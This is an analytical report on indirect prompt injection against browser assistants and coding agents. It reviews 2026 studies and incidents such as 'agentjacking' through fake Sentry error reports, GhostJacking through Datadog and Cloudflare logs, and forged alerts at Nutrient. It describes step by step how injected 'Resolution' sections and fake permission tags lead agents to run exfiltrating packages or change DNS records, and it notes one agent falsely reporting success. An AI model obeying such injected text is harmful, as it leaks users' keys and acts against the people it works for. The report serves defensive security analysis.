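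Real measurements with such pages would also leave much unknown. The test page comes from a blank origin with no accounts attached, so a click on a hidden link doesn't show that the assistant would go on to open the user's mail, find the right message and get past a request for approval. It also doesn't show that Reddit or Gmail would display the attacker's text in a form the assistant reads, or that anyone would visit the page. The test can also understate the risk, because a real email thread gives an attacker more to imitate than an invented warning does, and an assistant that ignores a pointless button might follow a request that suits the user's task.

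### Measurements from 2026

Wang and colleagues come closer to answering the question by checking whether private data moves between sites. They built imitations of ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks, email and pharmacies, and of five places where an attacker could write, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The user first asks the assistant to do something with the private data, then to do an ordinary task on the attacker's page. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

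They ran Comet and Atlas by hand, three times for each of the 50 pairings. Across all pairings, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs are too few to judge any one pairing, but the totals are hard to attribute to chance. The leak rate also varied greatly by site. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms and 12 of 30 on GitHub, perhaps because a request for personal details looks normal on a form.

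The set-up favors the attacker because the data is already in the assistant's history when it encounters the injection, whereas Comet had to fetch the login code. BrowserOS also leaked data on saved copies of real pages, at rates from 40% to 100%, which reduces the concern that the results depend on the imitation pages.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Perplexity, studied how much an attacker gains by revising an injection that fails. They gave seven models 1,024 tasks in a sandbox with pages, tools, messages and invented private data. Most of the original injections had been found on live websites. If an injection failed, other models rewrote it using the target model's response, for up to 64 attempts in all.

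| Target model | Original text, one attempt | Within 64 attempts | Attacks on the answer only | Attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
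| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last two columns split the results after revision by the attacker's goal. Attacks on the two most resistant models succeeded much less often when they had to change something, such as a file or a message, than when they only had to alter the model's answer.

Part of the rise comes from the larger number of attempts. By the formula from earlier, a 0.6% chance repeated 64 times gives at most about 32%. Kimi K2 reached 95.4%, so most of its rise came from rewriting the attack. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the actual 30.7%, which suggests that on most tasks the attack failed however often it was tried. These results come from models tested in a sandbox. A finished browser may add filters and requests for approval, and an attacker would have to revise the attack on a copy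 of that browser.

Success rates per attempt look far lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, in settings that included coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it. The competitors could read the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

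The best figures for a current product come from its maker, Anthropic. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests using attacks from professional security testers. Without extra safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. With the product's current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

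That is a large improvement on the assistant of late 2025. It seems inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' 30.7% for Sonnet 5, but the two tests used different attacks and safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether its testers could keep revising their attacks against the finished system, and its announcement doesn't mention Zenity's email, so the results don't establish that the email attack has stopped working.

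### Ordinary software flaws in the same products

Some attacks on these assistants have similar results but a different cause. In the Comet attack, the software worked as designed, but the model followed the wrong text. In other cases, a programming mistake gives an attacker the assistant's powers or lets them pose as its user. Correcting the code would help far more in those cases than improving the model.

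CVE-2026-0628 is a flaw in Chrome that let a malicious extension put its own script into a privileged page. Google fixed it in version 143.0.7499.192 in January 2026. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that the page could be Chrome's Gemini panel, which had access to local files, the camera and the microphone. The attacker had to persuade the user to install the extension, but the attack did not require a language model to follow malicious instructions.

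Claude's extension has had similar problems. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a flaw, found by the security company Koi, that let a malicious website silently insert prompts into the assistant. Anthropic patched it. Another company, LayerX, showed that a different extension with no permissions of its own could send Claude commands, such as a command to open a file in the user's Google Drive. Anthropic blocked such commands in the standard mode in version 1.0.70, but LayerX could still get them to work by switching Claude's extension into a privileged mode without asking the user.

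Both are called "prompt injection", and the attacker's text does reach the model. But the extension accepts that text through a channel meant for genuine commands, so it doesn't need clever wording to pass for the user's.

Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, take this furthest. Chrome draws each site's pages in a separate process, a renderer, so that an attacker who takes over one renderer can't reach other sites. Breaking out normally takes a second flaw. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source browsers with agents and seven extensions, and found that the agent can make the second flaw unnecessary:

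1. The victim's agent visits the attacker's page, which uses a memory error in the browser to take control of its own renderer.
2. The renderer sends the agent's background process a message in the format that the agent uses for the user's requests.
3. The background process doesn't check who sent the message and passes it to the model as a task from the user.
4. The agent carries out the task on other sites where the user is logged in.

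Eight of the nine products accepted forged requests. The exception, WebPilot, could only read and summarise certain pages, so it had few actions for an attacker to request. All nine let the attacker read stored data, such as the chat history, the user's name or the API key billed for the language model. In one demonstration the attacker got BrowserOS to download the victim's unpublished paper from a conference website and send out its abstract.

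Lee and colleagues think that indirect prompt injection is unlikely to manage tasks this complicated. That may be true of a typical attempt but not of a patient attacker, since Brave's and Zenity's demonstrations had about as many steps. Lee and colleagues' own attack is much harder to start because it needs a working browser exploit. They used known flaws in Chromium 130, an old version, and an up-to-date browser would have been safe from those. But by their count, Chrome had on average at least one new flaw every two months between 2023 and 2025 that let an attacker run code in a renderer. Trail of Bits also found that many browsers with agents run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

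## Attacks on coding agents that read error reports

In the Comet attack, the attacker had to steer an assistant through three websites to get one login code. Attacking a coding agent takes fewer steps, because the agent can often run commands on the developer's own computer, which may hold the keys to a company's servers and source code. In June 2026 Tenet Security showed that a fake error report can be enough to make such an agent run an attacker's code, a technique it calls "agentjacking". Agentjacking comes closer to what Willison asked for than anything demonstrated against Console Insights, because the developer only has to ask for help with an error.

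### Why anyone can send an error report

Services such as Sentry send developers reports of errors in visitors' browsers, which they would normally never hear about otherwise. Each report contains the error message, the stack trace and some context, such as what the visitor did just before the failure. Sentry groups similar reports into "issues" for the developer to work through.

The DSN has to be public because visitors' browsers need it to send reports, as VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* explains. Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish because it lets people add reports but not read existing ones.

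This was a reasonable design when only people read the reports. Someone could waste a developer's time by filling the list with nonsense, but the developer could ignore odd instructions in an error message. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* lists the message, tags, user information and stack trace among the fields an attacker can fill in.

Sentry also offers an MCP server, which lets a coding agent look up issues. When a developer asks the agent to fix unresolved issues, it calls one tool to list them and another to get the details of each.

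The danger comes from giving an agent access to both Sentry's server and a command line. The server doesn't run anything it finds in a report, and the developer probably set up the command line for other reasons, such as running tests, so someone who reviewed either tool alone might see little wrong with it. According to VPN Central, Sentry describes the server as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop, but each developer decides how much the agent may do without asking.

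### From a fake report to a running package

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describe the attack in this order:

1. The attacker finds a company's DSN in the JavaScript of its website.
2. The attacker uses the DSN to send Sentry a fake error report, which Sentry stores like any other.
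3. The report includes a false "Resolution" section, which recommends running a diagnostic package.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, and the agent fetches the report through MCP.
5. The agent takes the "Resolution" for Sentry's own advice, downloads the package from a public registry and runs it with the developer's rights.

The disguise relies on Markdown, which marks headings and code with ordinary symbols. Sentry's MCP server formats its answers in Markdown, so a heading in the attacker's text reaches the model in the same form as one of Sentry's. Tenet put Markdown in the error message and in the names of context fields, which a reader might expect Sentry to have chosen. Three backticks in a Console Insights prompt can also blur the boundary between the attacker's text and the text around it, but in Sentry's answers the attacker can imitate a whole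 section.

Tenet's package was a test. According to HEAL Security, it looked at environment variables, measured the size of configuration files for Amazon's cloud and for Docker (a tool for packaging software), inspected the computer's network connections, and reported back to Tenet. Tenet said the package collected limited metadata and did not steal secrets.

A criminal's package could also take the secrets. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep access keys in them. With a key to a cloud account, an attacker can use that account from another computer until somebody cancels the key. A GitHub token can give access to a company's private source code. The damage can continue long after the developer closes the agent. The package can print an ordinary-looking diagnosis while it sends the data, so the developer may not know to cancel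 anything.

Tenet argues that security software doesn't catch the attack because every step is authorised. The developer chose the agent, connected it to Sentry and allowed it to run commands. This explains well why software that looks for break-ins may not raise an alert, but Tenet's claim that "nothing catches it" is too strong. The attack still has to download a stranger's package and contact a server that the company has never used, and a company can restrict both. The claim also calls for some caution because Tenet specialises in protecting agents, and its post says that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack.

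### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a DSN that an attacker could use to put a report into their Sentry project. Of these, 71 had websites among the million most popular. Being counted doesn't mean that an organisation had connected a coding agent to Sentry, or that anyone there had run a stranger's code.

Tenet also reported an 85% success rate and said that more than 100 agents had acted on its fake reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that these agents were at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2,388 figure because the test code ran.

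Accounts differ on what the 85% measures. *A Fake Error Report Has an 85% Chance of Hijacking Your Claude Code* (2026), a blog post, gives it as the share of attack attempts that succeeded across more than 100 copies of three popular coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026) says that the 85% came from controlled tests against Claude Code, and that the 100 agents acted on fake reports in various "validation waves". Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026) describes an 85% success rate across more than 100 consenting organisations.

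Callahan's version best fits how the attack works. Tenet learned of a success when the package contacted Tenet's server. The server received nothing if an agent read the report and ignored it, or if no agent read it. So Tenet could count successes at other companies, but it couldn't work out a success rate unless those companies told it about the failures. In its own tests, it could see both successes and failures.

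Whichever version is right, the 85% probably describes what happens after an agent has read the report. In the earlier formula, it would be P(obey) × P(not stopped), with P(read) left out. The missing factor makes a large difference. If an attacker sent a report to all 2,388 organisations and an agent read it at 1% of them, the expected number of successes would be:

2,388 × 0.01 × 0.85 ≈ 20

At 20%, it would be about 406. The 1% and 20% are invented, but Tenet's results allow a rough guess at the true value. Suppose that Tenet sent reports to all 2,388 organisations, that 100 of them ran the package, and that the 85% applies to them:

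P(read) ≈ 100 ÷ (2,388 × 0.85) ≈ 0.05

On those assumptions, an agent read the report at about one in 20 exposed organisations. The share would be higher if Tenet sent reports to fewer of those organisations. One in 20 would be enough for an attacker who can send the same report to thousands of projects at almost no cost.

### Permission and consent

A success rate also depends on whether the agent is allowed to run commands without asking. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack* says the agents needed no further authorisation. According to Propelex, 15% of attempts failed because the agent asked for confirmation. If that is correct, the model tried to follow the attacker's instructions every time, and only the permission settings prevented a higher rate. But Propelex is a security company writing about another company's experiment, and its explanation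 for all the failures is unusually neat.

An agent's settings affect how much harm an attack can do. *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, says that the agent's default sandbox blocks network access while it runs commands. With that setting, a package could not send stolen keys to an attacker, and the agent presumably could not download the package at all. Yet Tenet lists Codex among the agents it hijacked, so either those copies ran with looser settings or somebody approved the connection. Hackread adds that the technique worked in automated cloud pipelines, where software builds and tests programs without a developer at the keyboard, so there may be nobody to approve or refuse a connection.

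Even when an agent asks for approval, a request to run a diagnostic looks normal to a developer who has just told it to fix an error. Approval is therefore a weaker safeguard here than when an agent asks to open Google Drive while summarizing an email, which looks out of place.

How to interpret the 100 cases depends partly on whether the organisations had consented. Propelex says they had, while HEAL Security and Hackread describe the same executions without mentioning consent. Tenet's package labelled its messages "ResponsibleDisclosure [SECURITY SCAN]", which would help a company that wasn't expecting the traffic. An engineer at the software company Nutrient did find an unfamiliar Sentry alert with a false "Resolution" section. Threat-pkg, a site that records malicious packages, describes one that gathered developers' files and used the same label under Tenet's name, but it calls the label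 fake. These reports make Propelex's claim of consent uncertain, but they don't prove that Tenet tested companies without asking.

If the companies had not agreed to the test, Tenet ran code on other people's machines without permission, even if it took little data. The results would also be better evidence of what an attacker can do, because the companies would have been in the same position as real victims. A company that has agreed to a test may prepare for it, or may choose an agent with generous permissions so that there is something to find.

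### An independent test with cloud logs

Shah (2026) tested a similar attack in *LogJack*, independently of Tenet. Shah put instructions into five kinds of imitation cloud logs and gave the logs to agents that were supposed to find faults and run commands to fix them. The benchmark has 42 pieces of text, 32 of them attacks. Eight models faced each attack five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 attempts per model and set.

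When agents were instructed to act on the logs, they ran the attacker's exact command in anywhere from 0% of attempts, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 86.2%, for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The attack could make six of the eight models download and run a script from the internet, which is close to what Tenet's agents did.

The highest result is almost the same as Tenet's 85%, but the lowest shows that this rate doesn't apply to all coding agents. A developer who changes the model may change the risk a great deal. The figures also count only exact copies of the command, so they may miss an agent that rewrote the command and still did the damage.

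The zero needs some care as well. Setting the earlier formula for *n* failed attempts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% gives a rough upper limit for *p* after a perfect score:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 160 attempts, the limit is about 1.9%. But five attempts with the same text aren't fully independent. If repeating a text added no information, *n* would be 32 and the limit about 8.9%. The limit for attacks like Shah's lies between the two, and it doesn't apply to better-written attacks.

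This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in Shah's test while Tenet's attack succeeded against Claude Code. Claude Code can run different Claude models. Tenet also wrote its text to match one product's layout, while Shah's attacks had to cover five kinds of log.

In Shah's tests, most models stopped running the command entirely when the prompt told them not to execute fixes, though Llama 3.3 70B still ran it in 30.0% of attempts. But Tenet found that agents ran its package even when detailed instructions told them to ignore untrusted data, and it concluded, in a statement quoted by Callahan, that a better prompt cannot fix the problem.

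The two results are compatible because the instructions depend on the model recognising different things. To ignore untrusted data, it must first recognise that the "Resolution" section came from a stranger, which the attacker has focused on hiding. It can obey a ban on executing fixes just by recognising that it is about to execute one. The ban works better for most models in Shah's test, but it also removes much of the reason for giving an agent a command line.

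### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026, and Sentry acknowledged it the same day. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry thought the problem should be handled by the makers of the models or by software placed between Sentry and the model. It did add a filter that blocks a specific piece of text from Tenet's reports, but an attacker can get around such a filter by changing the wording. All of this comes from Tenet's account of the exchange.

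Sentry has a good case on incoming reports. It can't give browsers a secret password for sending reports, because every visitor could read that too. It also can't simply reject reports that contain commands, because the error from a failed command normally includes the command. Vaughan's blog recommends sending reports through the company's own server so that the DSN doesn't appear on the website, and replacing any DSN that has already appeared there. This would make it harder to collect thousands of DSNs with a search engine. But the company's server must still accept reports from visitors' browsers, so an attacker targeting that company could send it a fake one. If the company replaces the DSN but still has browsers send reports directly to Sentry, the new DSN has to appear on the public page too.

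The case is weaker for outgoing text. Sentry also writes the MCP server, which controls how a report looks when it reaches the agent. The server could remove formatting from anything the sender wrote, so that a false "Resolution" no longer looked like part of Sentry's layout, and it could label the words that came from outside. The model might still follow instructions in that text, as many models do in tests with clearly labelled data. But the attacker could no longer make the text look as if Sentry had written it, which seems to be what makes the attack most convincing.

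Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, doesn't dispute Sentry's description but thinks responsibility should be shared. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), he compared this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who had to secure what. Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with a report, and Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell which packages that customer's developers should be installing. The customer knows both but may not realize that strangers can write error reports.

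### Datadog and Cloudflare

In August 2026 Tenet extended the attack to two other services under the name "GhostJacking". According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Sternberg and two colleagues presented it at the DEF CON security conference.

Datadog, like Sentry, monitors websites for faults and gives each site a key for sending data from visitors' browsers. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys publicly exposed. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent ran code and disclosed cloud credentials, much the same result as with Sentry.

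The Cloudflare attack starts differently. Cloudflare stands between websites and their visitors and blocks requests that look like attacks. When it blocks one, it copies the request word for word into a log:

1. The attacker sends the website a request that contains instructions for a language model and is suspicious enough for Cloudflare to block.
2. Cloudflare blocks the request and logs its text.
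3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent reads the attacker's text as a finding and changes the company's DNS records, the public directory entries that tell browsers and mail servers where to find the company.
5. The agent reports that it has solved the problem, while the company's domain now points to the attacker.

The attacker needs only the website's address, not a key. The firewall correctly blocks the request before it reaches the website, but it also passes the request's text to an agent that may have more power over the company than the website's software does. Tenable's attack on Gemini Cloud Assist used a log in a similar way, but Gemini could only show the victim a link, while this agent makes the change itself.

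An attacker who controls a company's domain can show visitors a copy of its website and collect their passwords, or receive email meant for the company, including password reset messages for other services. But the attack works only if the agent has permission to change DNS records. An agent that can only read the logs could at most recommend the change to the analyst, who could then question why blocked requests called for it. Reviewing a log doesn't require write access, so a company can remove this permission more easily than it can remove a coding agent's access to the command line.

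In its Sentry attack, Tenet added a second AI to the chain. Tenet told SecurityWeek that the attack turned one AI into "an insider that vouched for the attacker to the next". If the monitoring service's own assistant analyses a fake report and repeats its false remedy, a coding agent that later reads the analysis gets the advice from that assistant, with no obvious sign that it originally came from a stranger. Telling the agent to distrust error reports might not help, because the advice no longer appears in one. The "Copy to coding agent" button in Chrome's DevTools creates a similar risk, though a developer has to transfer the text.

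ThreatCluster's *GhostJacking* (2026) gives a success rate of 90% "against AI agents like Claude Code". Comparing this with the 85% from June, or using it to estimate a company's risk, would require the model's version, the number of attempts and the agent's permissions. ThreatCluster also says that the technique affects at least half of the Fortune 500, but SecurityWeek's figures are for product use, with nearly half of those companies using Cloudflare and nearly half using Datadog. They don't show how many let an agent read the logs and change the settings, so the 90% rate can't be applied to everyone who uses these services. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the attacks reported in August as controlled laboratory tests.

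### A remedy that looks like part of the job

Such attacks don't require a monitoring service. In mid-2026 Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which had earlier shown the fake alert in Gemini's email summaries, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code using a project that contained no malicious code, so inspecting its files beforehand would have revealed nothing harmful. Setting up the project produced an error, and Claude Code ran code supplied by the attacker while dealing with the error.

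The attacks start in different places, but in each one the attacker supplies both the problem and the fake remedy described earlier.

| Attacker's starting point | What the user wants | Supposed remedy | Power the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error report sent to Sentry | Fix the unresolved errors | Run a diagnostic package | Run commands |
| Data sent to Datadog | Investigate and fix errors | Run the attacker's code | Run commands |
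| Request blocked by Cloudflare | Review the blocked requests | Change DNS records | Edit the domain's settings |
| Project with a setup error | Get the project working | Run code supplied from outside | Run commands |

Sternberg told TechSpective that the version of prompt injection that works looks like a diagnostic step, not the command to forget earlier instructions that people often imagine. Sternberg thinks an agent that investigates an error and finds a solution treats the solution as the result of its own work, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. Tenet's tests can't show what goes on inside the model, but the explanation fits experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker's text imitated the model's own reasoning.

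The attack is also harder for anyone else to notice because it fits the user's goal. When Comet opened the user's mail while summarizing a Reddit discussion, a person or program comparing its actions with the user's request could have spotted that something was wrong. But developers run diagnostic tools every day, so it looks normal when a coding agent runs one after being asked to fix an error. The suspicious part is who published the tool, which can't be checked against the user's request.

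Code review lets a colleague reject an agent's bad change to a program before it reaches customers. But the agent runs diagnostics before it proposes a change, so the keys may already have been stolen by the time there is anything to review, and the change itself may be good.

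## Attacks found in real use

Tenet ran its attacks as tests. Criminals could send the same fake reports, but claims that they already do so are hard to compare, because people use "found in the wild" both for a sentence hidden on a web page that no model ever opened and for a company that has lost its keys. It helps to sort the evidence into four levels:

1. **Text found.** Somebody finds text on a web page or in a log that seems to be there to instruct a language model.
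2. **Text read.** A model had that text in its input.
3. **Instruction followed.** The model did what the text asked.
4. **Loss confirmed.** A person or organisation lost something as a result.

A web search can be enough to establish the first level. The second usually requires records from the tool's user or maker, and the fourth requires a victim who notices the loss, traces it to the text and says so publicly. I count a researcher's harmless package running on a real company's computer as the third level, so I put Tenet's 100 or so agents there.

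Tenet's August demonstrations were laboratory tests, so they don't count as real use. SC Media reports that one of them, the Datadog attack, worked on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted every attack in Shah's test with cloud logs.

### The forged alerts at Nutrient

On 3 June 2026, the channel where the software company Nutrient monitors errors in its live products began to receive alerts about a misconfigured profiler, a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes to run. Serana Warren and Matej Bukovinski describe the incident in Nutrient's *Emerging threats*.

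Someone used Nutrient's public DSN to send Sentry fake error reports written like repair instructions. The reports first said that no code needed fixing. A fake "Resolution" section then gave a command to download and run a diagnostic package, followed by what looked like the diagnostic's output from three days earlier, with a list of passed checks and one failure. The reports said this result was out of date and told the reader to run the tool again.

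The invented output also included an explanation for the package's absence from the project's code, since an agent that searched for it and found nothing might suspect the command. According to the output, the tool had already scanned the code and found nothing to change, and the package was a general tool that no project would list.

Sentry lets the sender of a report attach tags, which are short labels with values. Whoever sent these alerts used the tags to imitate an agent's permission settings. One tag listed the program that downloads and runs packages as an allowed command. In others, the sender wrote that the agent didn't need to search the code, that it had no access to files, and that the right kind of fix was to run a tool first.

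None of this could change what an agent was allowed to do, since the agent's software enforces its permissions and doesn't take them from an error report. The tags could work only by making the model treat the command as already approved and the alternatives as ruled out. The tags would mean little to a human reader, so Nutrient concluded that the sender was targeting machines. The sender also put a table with the same instruction in another field. Sentry rejected that field, but the text stayed in the event.

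The package's name differed by one letter from a name that Sentry really uses on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Many security scanners look for code that runs when a developer installs a package. This one had none, and its harmful part ran only when somebody gave the command in the alert. It then sent data to an outside server in two stages:

- First came the computer's name, the user's name, the current folder and every environment variable, with its value.
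- Next came details of the project, such as the addresses of its code repositories and recent commit messages, along with the presence and size of common credential files.

Nutrient's analysis found no sign that the package sent the contents of those credential files, but it did send environment variables, which may contain access keys. The package also checked whether it was running under Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or several other coding tools. Meanwhile, it printed ordinary information about the computer and a message that it had found no issues.

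The attack failed at Nutrient because an engineer was puzzled by the alert. It was 16 hours old, and a web search for the package found nothing, which is odd for a real fault in a live product. He asked the coding agent in his terminal to investigate the alert and pointed it to the suggested command. The agent refused, said the package looked like an imitation of a real one, and told him not to run it. Nutrient's security team then analyzed the package on a disposable virtual machine, without running it, and reported it to npm and Sentry.

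This case reaches the second level because the agent read at least the command, but Nutrient lost nothing. The refusal is encouraging, but it is a single case, and it was easier for the agent than those in Tenet's tests because the engineer was already suspicious and asked about one particular command. An agent told to fix all unresolved issues might come across the same command halfway through a long task, with no hint that anything was wrong. Nutrient also doesn't say whether the agent had read the tags, so we can't learn much from this case about how well fake permissions work.

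On 11 June a third package with a similar name entered OSV, a public database of flaws and malicious software in open-source packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), based on an analysis by Amazon's security scanner, describes almost the same program. The program sent all environment variables to the same domain as Nutrient's package and looked for the same kinds of coding tools. Comments in its code described the data collection as a platform compatibility check. The record makes it much less likely that Nutrient faced a one-off prank, but it lists no victims, so it doesn't raise the level of evidence.

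### A header that named Tenet

The package that Nutrient examined added a header to its traffic with Tenet Security's name and the words "ResponsibleDisclosure [SECURITY SCAN]". Responsible disclosure means reporting a flaw privately so that its owner can fix it before it becomes public. Nutrient and OSV both call the header fake, but neither explains how it established that. Nutrient thinks the header was meant to look harmless to anyone inspecting the traffic.

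The header matters because Tenet was running tests of its own at about this time, and reported the flaw to Sentry on the day Nutrient's alerts began. Published accounts of those tests, including HEAL Security, VPN Central and a blog post titled *Agentjacking*, allow a comparison:

| | Tenet's tests, as reported | The package in Nutrient's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False remedy | A "Resolution" section with a diagnostic package | The same |
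| Words in the header | "ResponsibleDisclosure [SECURITY SCAN]" | The same, with Tenet's name |
| How it sent data | Two requests, one after the other | The same |
| Credential files | Checked that they existed and how large they were | The same |
| Environment variables | Checked; Tenet says it took limited metadata and no secrets | Sent in full |
| Destination | A Tenet server | A domain without Tenet's name in it |

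The command in Tenet's test also had the same form as the one in the alerts, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*.

These similarities don't identify the sender, because anyone who had seen Tenet's test traffic could have copied the header. Tenet's post is dated 9 June, so anyone who copied the method for the 3 June alerts must have learned it from the tests or from another source. They could have learned it from the tests if those had already begun, because Tenet distributed its test package through npm, where anyone could download it. The difference in the environment variables is evidence that the two programs were not the same, since sending every access key on a machine goes well beyond what Tenet says it did.

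The malware record doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes what a program does, and a researcher's program can do the same things as a thief's. SecurityWeek's *Snyk Says 'Malicious' NPM Packages Part of Research Project* describes an earlier case in which a researcher warned about packages that seemed to collect data for an attacker, and the security company Snyk then said they were part of its own research. Packages that imitate Sentry may also come from different sources. OSV's *MAL-2026-5483* (2026) records another, from 9 June, that ran on installation, collected far less data and sent it to a different server.

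Neither Tenet nor Nutrient appears to have said publicly whether the alerts were connected with Tenet's tests, and their origin remains unresolved. If a criminal sent them, the incident was a real attempt to steal keys through a coding agent. If they came from research, it shows what such an attempt would look like but is weaker evidence of how often criminals try.

### What searches of the web found

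Error reports are private, so only the company that receives them can check them for injected text. In 2026, three companies published the results of searching public web pages for it.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on data the company collects about web pages in real use. Unit 42 found attackers using 22 techniques to hide or phrase instructions. Many were simple, such as setting the font size to zero. Others split an instruction between several parts of a page, or used a script to assemble it only after the page had loaded, so that a scanner would miss it.

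The most elaborate page advertised military glasses with an invented discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad-review system to approve it. Its creator had labelled the methods in the page's code, apparently to keep track of them. An attacker who can't see how the system reads a page has reason to try many methods, because only one has to work. Unit 42 reported the page in December 2025 as the first malicious case of its kind that it knew of, but it knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking agent in use.

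Unit 42 gives a dozen further examples and rates them by what the attacker wanted:

| Severity | Examples | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | Make a model produce nonsense or repeat a word thousands of times |
| Medium | 2 | Get a job candidate approved, or get only favourable reviews |
| High | 5 | Promote a fake betting site, or make an agent pay for something |
| Critical | 3 | Delete data, crash a computer or reveal private information |

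These examples were selected, so their proportions don't represent the web as a whole. Unit 42 rates the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attacks work. One of the critical cases is a hidden line on a website instructing an AI to delete its database. An agent with the right access could destroy a company's records by obeying it, but the line could also be a site owner's joke aimed at programs that copy the site. Another page contained commands to erase a computer's files and overload its processor, apparently to keep AI systems from collecting the page's content. Both would be harmless in a feature that only gives explanations but dangerous in a coding agent that reads web pages and runs commands without asking.

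Text that addresses an AI isn't necessarily an attack. Unit 42's article begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and Nutrient's includes an instruction to fetch a different version of the page. A search that counted every instruction to an AI as malicious would count both. Researchers have to judge what the writer intended, which is easy for a request to transfer money but much harder for a notice forbidding AI systems to summarise a page.

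The security company Forcepoint published ten more examples, and Google published an overlapping collection in the same week. infosecge's *Indirect Prompt Injection Goes Live-Fire* sorts them into four groups:

- Two aimed at payments. One gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other tried to direct payments to a donation link.
- At least one asked for a secret API key, the password-like code that a program uses to access a service. It also told the model not to analyse the page's code, perhaps to stop it from alerting the user.
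- Some falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden any AI to answer questions about the page.
- Others told the agent to credit a particular person with the page's content and send consulting enquiries to him.

The PayPal attack depends heavily on the victim's set-up. It would work only on an agent that can send payments from an account holding enough money, opens this particular page, follows its instructions, and doesn't ask for approval. An attacker can leave the page online for years at almost no cost and wait for one visitor who meets all these conditions, so the page's existence isn't evidence that such a visitor has come.

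infosecge concludes that injected text now has "measurable impact" on agents in real use, but names no victim and gives no measurement of a loss. All of these cases are therefore at the first level. They do establish that people other than researchers are writing such text and that some of them want money or keys, which was less clear a year or two earlier, when most known examples were lines like "hire me" hidden in a CV.

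The publication that week about a developer tool was a demonstration by Pillar Security, another security company. It showed that injected text could get past the strictest security setting of Antigravity, Google's AI-powered programming tool. The setting checked commands before they ran, but Antigravity treated its file search as a built-in tool rather than a command, so the setting didn't check it. Pillar used an option of the underlying search program to run a script. Google fixed the flaw on 28 February 2026, about seven weeks after Pillar reported it.

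### Agents that installed what they read

Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reported in September on a study that provides evidence for the third level outside a laboratory. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models and may tell them which software packages to use. Researchers collected 8,265 of these files and found 120, each on a different site, that pointed to packages or domain names nobody had registered. A stranger could register any of these names, which may have been mistakes or may have lapsed.

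The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that contacted their server. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it. A few dozen more did so over time, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

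This is strong evidence that coding agents at real companies install software because a web page mentions it, since the researchers could see the installations and didn't need to persuade anyone to take part. It isn't quite prompt injection, though, because the researchers wrote none of the text that the agents read. The websites' owners had written it in good faith, and the agents did roughly what those owners intended. The researchers controlled only the software that the agents found under the name on the page.

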